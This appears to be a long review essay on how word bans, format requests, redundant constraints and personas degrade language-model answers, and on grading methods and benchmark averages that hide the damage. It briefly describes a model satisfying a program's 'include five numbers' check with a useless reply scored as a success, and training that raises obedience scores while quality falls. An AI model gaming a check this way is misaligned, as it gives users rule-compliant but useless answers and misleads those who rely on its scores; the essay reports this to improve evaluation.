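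Models may also learn to put the rule ahead of the answer because training rewards them for it. This explanation and the one based on a narrow set of templates could both be true. Potraghloo and colleagues cannot separate them, because their base and tuned models differ by everything that happened after pretraining.

### The argument that models plan a short answer

The researchers use "failure of planning" to mean that the model settles on a brief answer as soon as it reads the question and the ban together, although it could write a longer one. Their main evidence is the rewriting experiment, in which Llama kept 96% of its normal length when it revised a finished draft. Under the same two bans, on commas and on "the", Mistral kept 91% and Qwen 59%.

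In one example of a large drop in length, Qwen explained vaccines in 402 words when unrestricted and in 55 words when it could not use "the". The longer answer, rewritten without "the", had 323 words and kept all seven of its steps.

The comparison counts only words, and it is uneven because only the rewriting prompt asked the model to remain comprehensive. A fairer test would add the same request to the prompt containing the original question and the ban. If that restored most of the length, the cause would more likely be a wrong guess about how much the user wanted to read than a failure of planning, and developers could fix it by adding one sentence to the prompt.

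Another useful test would block the banned words in software without mentioning them to the model, which would separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of losing the words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, tried something similar with the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related ones. They either told Google's small Gemma 3 model which words to avoid or had software stop it from writing them. Gemma also acted as the guesser, and the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 11% of the descriptions written under the instruction and 17% of those written with the software block. They suggest that the instruction makes the model overly cautious. The difference comes from only 194 cards, and every description had a limit of 30 words, so this is weak evidence that the instruction has the same effect on long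 answers.

The second argument for a planning failure uses a probe, a simple formula that tries to read information from a model's internal state. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. Potraghloo and colleagues took this list, h, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They then fitted weights w and a constant b to predict the length of the answer:

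predicted length = w · h + b

They measured the accuracy of these predictions with R², using prompts that they had left out when fitting the formula:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

An R² of 1 means that every prediction was exact, 0 means the probe did no better than guessing the average length every time, and a negative value means it did worse. At the best layer, R² was 0.51 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama and 0.93 for Qwen-2.5. Across five tuned models, R² was higher where the bans had done more damage, with a correlation of 0.92. The researchers conclude that a short answer is already determined when the model finishes reading the prompt.

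R² would rise with the severity of the loss even if the probe had found nothing about a plan, because each probe was fitted to a mixture of prompts: 40 questions with no ban, the same 40 with the comma ban, and the same 40 with the ban on "the". If unrestricted answers averaged 400 words and restricted ones 60, with a standard deviation of 60 words in each group, a probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a ban would have an R² of 0.88. If the restricted answers averaged 250 words instead, its R² would be 0.58.

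A better test would fit the probe to prompts that all have the same ban, or none. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used ordinary requests without bans and could predict the length of tuned models' answers from the prompt. This supports the idea that information about length is present before the answer begins. But some questions call for longer answers, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the type of question. If changing the internal state also changed the answer's length, that would be stronger evidence of a plan.

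Dong and colleagues also found weaker but positive correlations in base models. Potraghloo and colleagues had reported negative R² for their base models and concluded that tuning creates the internal signal. But they used only 30 samples for the base models, each described by thousands of numbers, so their probes could easily have missed a signal.

Finally, the researchers tested whether long answers without commas or "the" are too improbable for a model to write. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The rewritten answers had only 1.15 and 1.51 times the perplexity of unrestricted ones under the base versions of Llama and Mistral. For Qwen the ratio was 2.54, which fits its poorer recovery.

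They rely most on Qwen's short answers having a higher perplexity than its long rewrites (5.6 against 5.1), which they take to show that the model was not just taking the most probable path. But the probability of a whole answer with N tokens is the perplexity raised to the power −N. Since the rewrites are several times as long, the short answers are still far more probable overall. The rewriting experiment therefore remains the best evidence that these models can do better than they do.

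### Instructions that companies use

The more realistic instructions that Potraghloo and colleagues tested also made answers less comprehensive. With GPT-4o as the judge again, the ratings changed by these percentages:

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6 | −20.2 |
| No preamble | −17.6 | −40.4 |
| Hedged claims | −26.4 | −26.8 |
| Plain language | −33.1 | −50.1 |
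| All four | −22.5 | −34.4 |

The researchers think these instructions, except the one to use plain language, give the model no reason to write less. That seems right for professional tone, and also for hedging, which should make an answer slightly longer by adding phrases like "may" or "evidence suggests". These results are probably the most worrying for a company, because the instructions are common and losing the content serves no purpose.

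The ban on preambles is harder to interpret. When told to skip openers such as "Great question!" and start with the first substantive sentence, Qwen cut its answers from 448 words to 113. A model could reasonably take this instruction as a sign that the user is in a hurry. The paper instead proposes that the friendly opener triggers the template for a detailed answer, so suppressing it makes the answer collapse. Yet Qwen's unrestricted answer about vaccines had no such opener and still ran to 402 words. Counting how many unrestricted answers began with an opener would be an easy way to test this explanation.

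Some users would prefer the 113-word answer. The judge rated both usefulness and comprehensiveness, but the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.99, so they cannot be used to find cases where a shorter answer would have served the user just as well. A company that wants brief replies should judge them by whether they contain what its customers need.

### Newer models and other tasks

The models in these experiments were small or old by late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the word and punctuation bans on the leading models. The closest result comes from Yoon and colleagues, who tested frontier models on IFBench, a benchmark that adds automatically checkable requirements to ordinary requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as judges. Every model tested both ways answered well without the added requirement and worse with it, and the models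 that obeyed the requirements most often tended to lose the most quality.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, scored 9.33 out of 10 for its explanation when given only the request. When also required to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The program marked this reply as a success. Requirements like this one are stranger than a comma ban, so a comma ban may not cause a drop of the same size, but the result shows that newer models can also follow a rule while failing to give a useful answer.

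Other recent work leaves the question open because it measures only whether models follow the constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on 36 kinds of constraint, such as bans on certain letters and words. GPT-5.5 did best, satisfying every constraint in 64% of prompts.

Banning words can improve accuracy on questions with one right answer. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, gave six models 130 reasoning problems and banned 20 filler words such as "very" and "just". Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 89.7%, although the answers became shorter. On ethical dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 also used about half as many list items, headings and other structural markers. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models.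 Sonnet 4 improved by about 10 points, while GPT-4o-mini, which had lost 31% of its comprehensiveness under Potraghloo and colleagues' bans, got slightly worse.

These findings are compatible, because an explanation of vaccines gets worse if it omits half the relevant facts, while the solution to a logic problem may need only a few correct steps. Direct requests for brevity show a similar pattern. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, asking for short answers raised the accuracy of large models by 26 points and lowered that of small ones by 3. But the study used 115 problems chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Large models did unusually badly on those problems with the standard prompt, so almost any change to it might have raised their scores.

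## How formats, redundant instructions and personas affect task performance

Some instructions change the layout of a model's answer or the role in which it writes, rather than its vocabulary. Requests for a layout are common because software has to read the answers. For example, a program that sorts customer complaints may ask for JSON, a text format that puts each piece of information in a labelled field. Estimates of how such requests affect accuracy range from a loss of more than 60 percentage points to a small gain. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers wrote their prompts and read the answers.

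### The dispute over JSON

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five small or inexpensive models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, asking for answers in ordinary text or in a format with labelled fields (JSON, XML or YAML). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 76.6% in ordinary text to 49.3% in JSON, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 86.5% to 23.4%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy barely fell. Classification often improved. For example, Gemini picked the right diagnosis from 49 diseases for 41.6% of patients in ordinary text and 60.3% in JSON. The researchers concluded that strict formats hinder reasoning but can help with classification, possibly by narrowing the choice of answers.

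They also tested JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON but does not fix the order of the fields. In this mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 1.8% of the puzzles in Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names, compared with 56.7% in ordinary text. Every JSON-mode response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A language model generates text in order, so reasoning that follows the answer cannot improve it.

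The same thing can happen in ordinary prose. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that told the model to work through the situation first, it correctly chose driving in all 20 trials. Jo then put the same method inside a long interview-coaching prompt that also said "Lead with specifics". With that prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One answer began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. The test used only one question, and the two prompts differed in much more than the order of reasoning and answer, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

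Some of the losses that Tam and colleagues measured came from output that software could not parse. This happened with 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers on GSM8K, which is close to the model's 63-point drop. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Haiku scored 87.0%, so it could still do the arithmetic. Software could almost always parse GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, so its drop needs another explanation.

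Kurt disputed the whole finding in *Say What You Mean*. Kurt has a commercial interest in the question as an employee of .txt, which makes Outlines, a library that forces models to write in a given format. Kurt's main objection is that the prompts were unequal. In one JSON-mode test, the prompt for Llama-3-8B included the instruction that it "must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, describe the tool or name the fields.

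Kurt also criticized the use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers. One set of Llama's ordinary-text answers was marked 35% correct with a strict search pattern, 57% with Haiku and 61% with a more flexible pattern. With better prompts, Llama scored 1 to 4 points higher on all three reasoning tasks with an enforced format than without one.

However, Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that on two of these tasks Kurt's "unstructured" prompts also asked for JSON. Those comparisons measured the effect of enforcing the format and left out any effect of asking for it. Castillo rewrote the prompts so that one condition used plain text, and added GPT-4o-mini. The table shows accuracy in plain text and then in JSON with enforced fields:

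| Task | Llama-3-8B, three examples in prompt | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | GPT-4o-mini, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.0 → 79.5 | 94.3 → 93.5 | 93.9 → 93.0 |
| Last Letter | 74.0 → 78.0 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 92.0 → 93.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | 42.7 → 43.9 | 95.1 → 89.8 | 92.7 → 65.9 |

Kurt's conclusion held for Llama on these tasks, but not for GPT-4o-mini on Shuffled Objects, where the model has to track items through a series of swaps. Adding examples to the prompt made the loss in accuracy much worse, and Castillo could not remove it by adjusting the wording. The evidence from 2024 therefore supports a narrower claim than Tam and colleagues made. JSON can lower accuracy for particular combinations of model, task and prompt, but badly written prompts and unreadable answers exaggerated the effect.

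### Separating the request from the decoder

A developer who enforces a format requests it in the prompt and also uses a decoder that blocks invalid tokens, a technique called grammar-constrained decoding. If x_t is the next token and x_<t is the text so far, the new probabilities are:

p_GCD(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is valid]

The last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

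A known flaw of this method is that it does not look ahead. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 90% and token B 10%, and the grammar permits both. After A, only 1% of what the model would write fits the grammar, while after B all of it does. If the model wrote freely and the developer kept only the valid answers, about 8% of them would start with A. The decoder instead starts with A 90% of the time and then forces the model into continuations it would rarely write. Researchers have developed several methods to correct this distortion, on the assumption that the decoder causes most of the loss.

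Lee and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing answers to the same prompt with and without the blocking. They used ten models, six with open weights and four closed, and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for typesetting). The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, logic puzzles and open-ended writing.

On the three reasoning tasks, requesting a format lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points, although it raised the share of answers in a valid format from 55.7% to 92.2%. Adding examples or a description of the format to the prompt did not remove the loss in accuracy.

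The decoder's average effect is small partly because blocking improved scores on some logic puzzles, which offsets larger losses elsewhere. For mathematics in JSON, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points from the request and another 4.3 from the blocking. SmolLM3, the smallest model, lost 11.9 points without blocking and 22.8 with it. The request still causes more of the loss overall, but the decoder can add to it when a developer needs mathematical answers in JSON.

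Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons against free-form answers, one for each combination of six models, three tasks, four formats and two decoder settings. Using McNemar's test, which compares results question by question, they found a statistically significant loss in 72 comparisons and a significant gain in 4. At their 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four gains and about as many losses, far fewer than the 72 losses they found. Those losses are not independent, however, because each model answered each question only once in free form, and those answers served as the baseline for all eight comparisons on a task. One lucky free-form run could therefore make several formats look harmful at once. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the losses, while GPQA accounted for only 6, partly because small losses are hard to detect with its 198 questions.

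Individual answers changed much more than the averages did. About 24% of the answers that were correct in free form became wrong when the prompt requested a format. Since 61.5% of the free-form answers were correct, those losses amount to about 15 points of accuracy, yet average accuracy fell by only about 4. Answers that changed from wrong to right must account for most of the difference. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so variation between runs probably caused many of the changes in both directions, though it would have taken a second free-form run to measure how many.

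Answers flipped from right to wrong most often where the format changed their length most, with flip rates above 40% at the extremes. Most formatted answers were shorter, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Less written reasoning may cause the errors, but hard questions may also produce answers that vary more in both length and correctness.

Requesting LaTeX also lowered a judge's ratings of the writing by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100 in the five models tested. To check whether the markup itself caused the drop, the researchers removed it and had the judge rate the plain text. The ratings barely changed, which suggests that the writing was worse.

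### Which models lose accuracy, and how to recover it

Three of the four closed models lost almost nothing on the reasoning tasks when the prompt only requested a format. Averaged across all formats, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano each gained 2.5, and the older gpt-5-nano lost 5.2. Enforcing a format could still hurt performance, as when gpt-5.4-nano's scores collapsed under an XML grammar.

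The gains came largely from the logic puzzles, where gpt-5.4-nano improved by 7 to 14 points. Lee and colleagues read 100 pairs of answers from each of the two models that improved most and found that the free-form failures were mostly genuine reasoning errors. A template with a field for reasoning may have led the models to work more carefully. If so, the free-form prompt was a weak baseline, and a better one might have shown a smaller gain or even a loss. But the average changes for these three models stay within 1.5 points of zero when the puzzles are excluded, so their robustness to the format request does not depend on the puzzles.

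The open models recovered most of their accuracy when they solved the problem before formatting the answer. One way to do this is to let the model answer freely, then send a second request asking it to convert the answer to the required format. Compared with answering directly in the format, this method significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for 2. It roughly doubles the number of tokens, which may be too slow or expensive for some products.

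Part of the improvement must have another source, because the two-step answers sometimes scored higher than the original free-form ones, which reformatting alone could not achieve. On GPQA, for example, OLMo 3.1 32B scored about 8 points higher with two steps than in free form. The second step may have corrected or completed some answers, or made them easier for the scoring software to find. Asking for the answer a second time in free form would separate the benefit of a second pass from that of delaying the format.

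Models with a separate reasoning phase can do both steps in one request. With reasoning on, the open models' formatted answers scored at most about 3 points below their free-form answers, averaged across formats. Reasoning did not help with writing, where LaTeX lowered Qwen3-32B's ratings by 8.4 points with reasoning on and 6.8 with it off. A mathematical result is settled by the time the reasoning ends, but an essay's quality depends on text the model still has to write.

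### Instructions that the model had already followed

Qi and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls even when instructions are redundant. They took features of a model's correct answer and made them requirements for a second attempt. For example, if the answer had 18 sentences, the instruction might be "Write at least 18 full sentences". They added five such constraints to each prompt, covering method, style, structure, length and keywords.

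Their measure, SUSTAINSCORE, is the share of previously solved problems that the model solves again:

SUSTAINSCORE = Pr[correct with constraints | correct without constraints]

The 21 models they tested all scored below 100% in mathematics, in questions that require combining several facts, and in code. These five show the range:

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-fact questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
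| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 90.3 | 70.6 | 42.8 | 67.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

GPT-4.1-mini also scored 90.9% on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, so obeying instructions well did not protect its code.

SUSTAINSCORE is 100% minus the negative flip rate, applied to a change of prompt instead of a change of version, so it will usually be below 100% even if the constraints have no effect. Suppose the constraints have no effect and a model always solves 60 of 100 problems, solves another 20 half the time, and never solves the rest. It will solve about 70 on the first attempt and about 65 of those 70 on a second, which gives a SUSTAINSCORE of 93%.

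The researchers used a temperature of zero, but any change to the prompt can still flip a borderline answer. Six models scored between 93% and 98% in mathematics on lengthened prompts without constraints. With the constraints, their scores were 2.9 to 8.0 points lower, about 5 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the six, lost 3.3 points in mathematics, a small enough drop that a harmless rewording might have caused all of it.

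There is no such control for the other two tasks, where it would matter more. Models answered only 13% to 45% of the multi-fact questions correctly on the first attempt, and many of those correct answers may have been borderline. The constraints may well have caused part of the large losses on these questions, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

One coding problem asked for a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and a constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote correct logic but called the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting", so the test, which checked for the original name, marked the answer wrong. This was a real failure, because a program that calls the function would break and the model could have put the word in a variable name instead. But the model had not become worse at solving the problem, although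 it failed to keep the two instructions apart.

Mistakes like this may explain why keyword constraints lowered performance so much in code. When Qi and colleagues added one kind of constraint at a time, the smaller models still solved 70.0% of their previously solved code problems with a keyword constraint and 87.4% with a structural one. In mathematics, the figures were 89.0% and 90.3%.

Other failures were reasoning errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then added these up to 86 instead of 122. The constraints were present, but this example does not show that they caused the error. The researchers also found that models paid more attention to the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones, meaning that the constraints had more influence on the calculation of each new token. They suggest that this extra attention interferes with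 reasoning. However, the link between attention and failure is a correlation, and harder problems could cause both more attention to the constraints and more errors.

They also compared training methods and found that models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics kept more of their performance. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 95.8% on mathematics, compared with 92.8% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model built on the same base. But it scored only 52.8% on IFEval, compared with 87.4%, and a model that ignores constraints is less affected by them. Where the two kinds of model followed instructions about equally well, the models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead by only one or two points.

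### Assigning a persona

People often tell a model to answer as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, hoping for a more expert answer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found that this often works, but the model then breaks more of the user's other instructions.

The researchers started from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and wrote each request with and without the role. Both versions included the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Eight models continued each conversation for up to five turns with a simulated user, which gave about 1,340 pairs per model. A judge, Qwen3.5-397B, answered the same yes-or-no questions about the responses to both versions, with instructions to ignore the rules that the program checked. The researchers converted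 its answers to a score from 1 to 5.

The table shows how scores changed for six of the models when the prompt included a persona. Expert depth and procedural quality (whether the answer is complete and usable) are on the five-point scale. Rule-following is the percentage-point change in the share of prompts for which the model obeyed every rule.

| Model | Expert depth | Procedural quality | Rule-following |
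|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −17.0 |

In one case, the prompts asked for a framework to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries, and differed only in whether they included the phrase "as a data scientist". The model described a generic prediction method without the phrase, but with it warned that the large amounts of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. Its score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

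Part of the general improvement came from longer answers. Among pairs of Qwen answers with similar lengths, the gain in expert depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 and the gain in procedural quality from 0.69 to 0.23. Three human raters mostly agreed with the judge on both measures, but other model judges were less consistent. Ji and colleagues had four judges rescore 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B. Three found a gain in expert depth of between 0.28 and 0.37, but Claude Opus 4.8 found a gain of only 0.05. The original judge found a gain of 0.35 on these pairs, compared with 0.96 on the full set, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

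The loss in rule-following is more convincing, because it appeared in all eight models, a program measured it, and adjusting for length did not reduce it. Models mostly kept to rules about titles and section labels, but more often broke rules that affect the whole text, such as word limits, keywords and forbidden words. The researchers think the detailed style a persona encourages competes with these rules.

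The gain and the loss may be connected, because a model that exceeds a word limit has more room for expert detail and the judge did not penalize the extra length. Comparing expert depth only in pairs where both answers obeyed every rule would show how much of the benefit remains for users who need the rules followed. The study also had no placebo, such as a neutral phrase in place of the role, so some of the loss could come from adding any phrase, though that seems unlikely to account for 17 to 30 points.

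Personas also led six of the eight models to include slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics or institutions that did not come from the conversation. The largest change was 0.12 on the five-point scale. For the Qwen models, the increase disappeared after adjusting for length, because longer answers had more room for such claims. The increase still matters, since users receive the longer answers. The judge did not look anything up, so some of these details may have been true.

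### Why format requests and word bans give different results

GPT-4o-mini's explanations became 31% less comprehensive when Potraghloo and colleagues banned punctuation, lists and common words. In another study, three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and gpt-5.4-nano, lost almost nothing when asked for a format. The two studies used different constraints and measured different things, so their results don't establish that developers have since fixed the problem.

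GPT-4o-mini did badly under word bans, but in Castillo's tests without examples, putting its short answers into JSON lowered its score by less than one point on school mathematics and not at all on Last Letter. This suggests that differences in the constraints and the scoring matter. JSON adds labels around an answer without changing the sentences inside it, whereas a comma ban affects how the model builds most of its sentences. The scoring also differs, because a shorter answer loses no points when only the final result counts.

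Training probably matters too. Companies sell structured output as a feature, so they have a strong reason to train models for it and little reason to train them to write without commas. gpt-5.4-nano failed with enforced XML but not with JSON, which fits this explanation. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell from outside whether specific training, broader training or greater scale made the newer closed models resistant.

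Recent closed models are still affected by some prompt additions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both broke many more rules when they had a persona. The LaTeX writing test included only one closed model, gpt-5-nano, whose ratings fell by 4.8 points, so the three resistant models have shown resistance only on questions with a right answer. A further test could have these three models write long explanations in plain text, in JSON and without commas, with one judge comparing the three versions. This would show whether the models have overcome the problem or have only been tested where it is small.

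## What graders and benchmark scores fail to show

An answer can lose much of its content with only a small drop in its score. Potraghloo and colleagues found this when they had GPT-4o-mini grade answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote with and without bans on certain words and punctuation. The bans lowered the average rating by 3.5% when the judge rated each answer on its own, and by 23.4% when it saw a restricted and an unrestricted answer together and rated both.

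### Grading answers one at a time

The table breaks these averages down by ban. It also gives the share of answers that obeyed each ban, according to a program.

| Instruction | Obeyed (%) | Rating change, graded alone (%) | Rating change, side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 99.2 | −5.4 | −27.0 |
| No colons | 65.8 | −4.5 | −26.8 |
| No semicolons | 100.0 | −3.2 | −24.4 |
| No lists | 100.0 | 0.0 | −12.9 |
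| No "the" | 92.5 | −2.8 | −22.6 |
| No connecting words | 98.3 | −0.5 | −19.1 |
| No commas or colons | 98.3 | −7.0 | −29.8 |
| No commas or lists | 95.8 | −4.6 | −24.1 |
| Average | 93.7 | −3.5 | −23.4 |

A judge that sees only one answer can notice a missing fact only by working out what a complete answer would have contained, and the answer to a question like "Explain how vaccines work" has no fixed length. A short answer therefore looks good if every sentence is clear and correct. Potraghloo and colleagues explain the small drop in ratings this way; the restricted answers still had average ratings between 7.94 and 8.54 out of 10. When the judge sees the full answer next to the short one, it can identify the missing steps and examples.

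Single-response grading still ranked the eight instructions in almost the same order as side-by-side grading, from the joint ban on commas and colons down to the ban on lists. Most of the losses seem to have shown up in the single-response scores, but over a much narrower range. A drop of 0.3 points may still be detectable, depending on how much ratings vary from answer to answer. The list ban, however, produced no drop in these scores.

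### How much of the gap comes from the method

The two gradings differed in what they measured, as well as in whether the judge saw a second answer. The single-response figure appears to average four qualities (informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness), while the side-by-side figure covers only comprehensiveness. A short, plain answer can score well on clarity, which would partly offset a loss of depth in the average.

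That probably explains only some of the gap. The average of the four qualities fell by about 0.3 points from 8.54. If three of the qualities had stayed the same, the fourth would have fallen by about 1.2 points, or 14%. For depth to fall by 23%, the other three would have had to rise by a combined 0.8 points, which is unlikely for answers that left out so much information.

The judge's instructions also differed between single answers and pairs. For single answers, the judge was to ignore formatting. For pairs, it was to "be discriminating, use the full scale", score very brief answers from 1 to 3, and count "structured explanation" towards comprehensiveness. This difference matters most for the list ban, where some of the 12.9% loss may be a penalty for obeying the ban.

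Side-by-side grading can also exaggerate differences through contrast. Mistral's unrestricted answers to the 40 questions averaged 8.15 next to answers without lists, which GPT-4o-mini rated highly, and 8.90 next to the much weaker answers without commas or colons. The average for Llama's unrestricted answers varied by only 0.2 points across the bans, while its restricted answers scored 1.2 to 2.8 points lower. But these figures can't show how much being graded next to a stronger answer lowered the restricted answers' ratings.

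Judges may also reward length or a confident tone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and then ran the judge again. Across four openly available judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers side by side and in about 9% when it scored each separately. The figures for wordiness alone were almost the same.

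Tripathi and colleagues also had judges evaluate pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, as a program had confirmed. The judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when they compared the answers side by side, even though the researchers had told them to disregard length. When they scored the answers separately, they gave 85% to 93% of the pairs equal scores.

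These results are good evidence of bias in side-by-side grading, but weaker evidence that separate scores are better. If nearly every answer gets the same score, irrelevant changes will rarely affect the scores, but neither will relevant ones. That may be what happened with Llama's answers. Separate scoring is also easier to fool with answers written to deceive the judge, according to the review of earlier work in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025).

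Potraghloo and colleagues' human raters found a loss of similar size, but they also saw the answers in pairs, so contrast could have affected their ratings. The loss is real, and 3.5% almost certainly understates it, but it is unclear how much 23.4% overstates it, if at all. A fair comparison of the two methods would use the same criterion, scale and instructions.

Testers can make single-response grading more sensitive by giving the judge a list of points that a good answer should cover, written before anyone has seen the model's answers. The judge can then mark a point as absent without a second answer for comparison. For side-by-side grading, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) had the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them. This reduced the biases, improved results on a benchmark of deceptive answers, and did better than single-response grading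 on MT-Bench. Where single-response and side-by-side grading disagree strongly, a person should read the answers.

### Scoring only obedience

Many instruction-following benchmarks don't use judges. IFEval, for example, has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction, such as "no commas" or "write exactly 100 words". A program checks each instruction, and under the strict score a prompt passes only if the answer meets all of them. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so a model that replied "Yes" to every question would always pass the "no commas" check.

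Potraghloo and colleagues' data show that a model can obey a ban while its answers get much worse. Qwen-2.5-7B obeyed the comma ban in 97.5% of its answers, but GPT-4o's rating of their comprehensiveness fell by 71%. It obeyed the semicolon ban in only 83.3% of its answers, yet the rating fell by just 41.5%. An obedience test would have flagged semicolons as Qwen's main problem and passed the comma ban, which did the most damage. The test would have been similarly misleading for Llama, whose only poor obedience result was on colons.

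This is a particular risk when a developer trains a new version to pass such checks. Yoon and colleagues found that such training can make a model more obedient while its answers get worse, so its benchmark score would rise despite the regression.

The tester should score obedience and quality separately but also report how many answers pass both checks, because that number can't be calculated from the two averages. If 90% of answers obey and 90% are adequate, the share that do both could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. It also helps to report separately how many answers obey but are inadequate, since an obedience score counts them as passes.

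### Averages that combine gains and losses

Even when only instruction-following matters, a single average can hide a trade-off. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. The weights and task prompts stayed the same. Turning reasoning on lowered the prompt-level pass rate by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, which looks like a small, general decline.

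But between 10% and 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. With Qwen3-14B, for example, 4.8% of prompts improved and 5.4% got worse, a net drop of only 0.6 points. The changes also varied by type of constraint. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for planning constraints, which involve counting or coordinating parts of the whole answer. It lowered the pass rate by 8.5 points for precision constraints, which require an exact local form that one stray punctuation mark can break. The pass rate for the remaining constraints barely changed.

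Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing which constraints had gained or lost on Qwen3, so the groups were bound to show some difference on those models. Applying the same groups to four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family gives better evidence. Reasoning improved all four on planning constraints, by 10.6 to 20.1 points, and worsened all four on precision constraints, by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Three of the Hunyuan models improved on the whole benchmark and the fourth did not change, so the two families' overall scores moved in different directions although both families showed the same trade-off.

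Length seems to account for much of the loss in precision, since a longer answer has more places for a mistake. Among pairs of Qwen3 answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points, while the gain on planning constraints was still 3.6 to 4.7 points. These comparisons used only 24% to 58% of the data and left out the answers whose length changed most, so they don't establish that length was the cause. The full loss of 8.5 points is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to turn reasoning on, because users will receive answers of whatever length the model writes.

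The same problem affects averages across subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A software company that switched models based on the overall score could end up with a worse model for its work.

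Testers can avoid this by reporting results for each type of constraint or subject alongside the average. They should either choose the groups before looking at the results or use new data to check any pattern they notice afterwards, as Senthil Kumar did.

### Tests that are too easy

If a model gets nearly every question right, moderate damage hardly changes its score. This is a ceiling effect. To see how it works, suppose an update reduces the odds of a correct answer on every question by 40%. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the old chance of success, so the new chance is:

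p_new = 0.6p / (1 − 0.4p)

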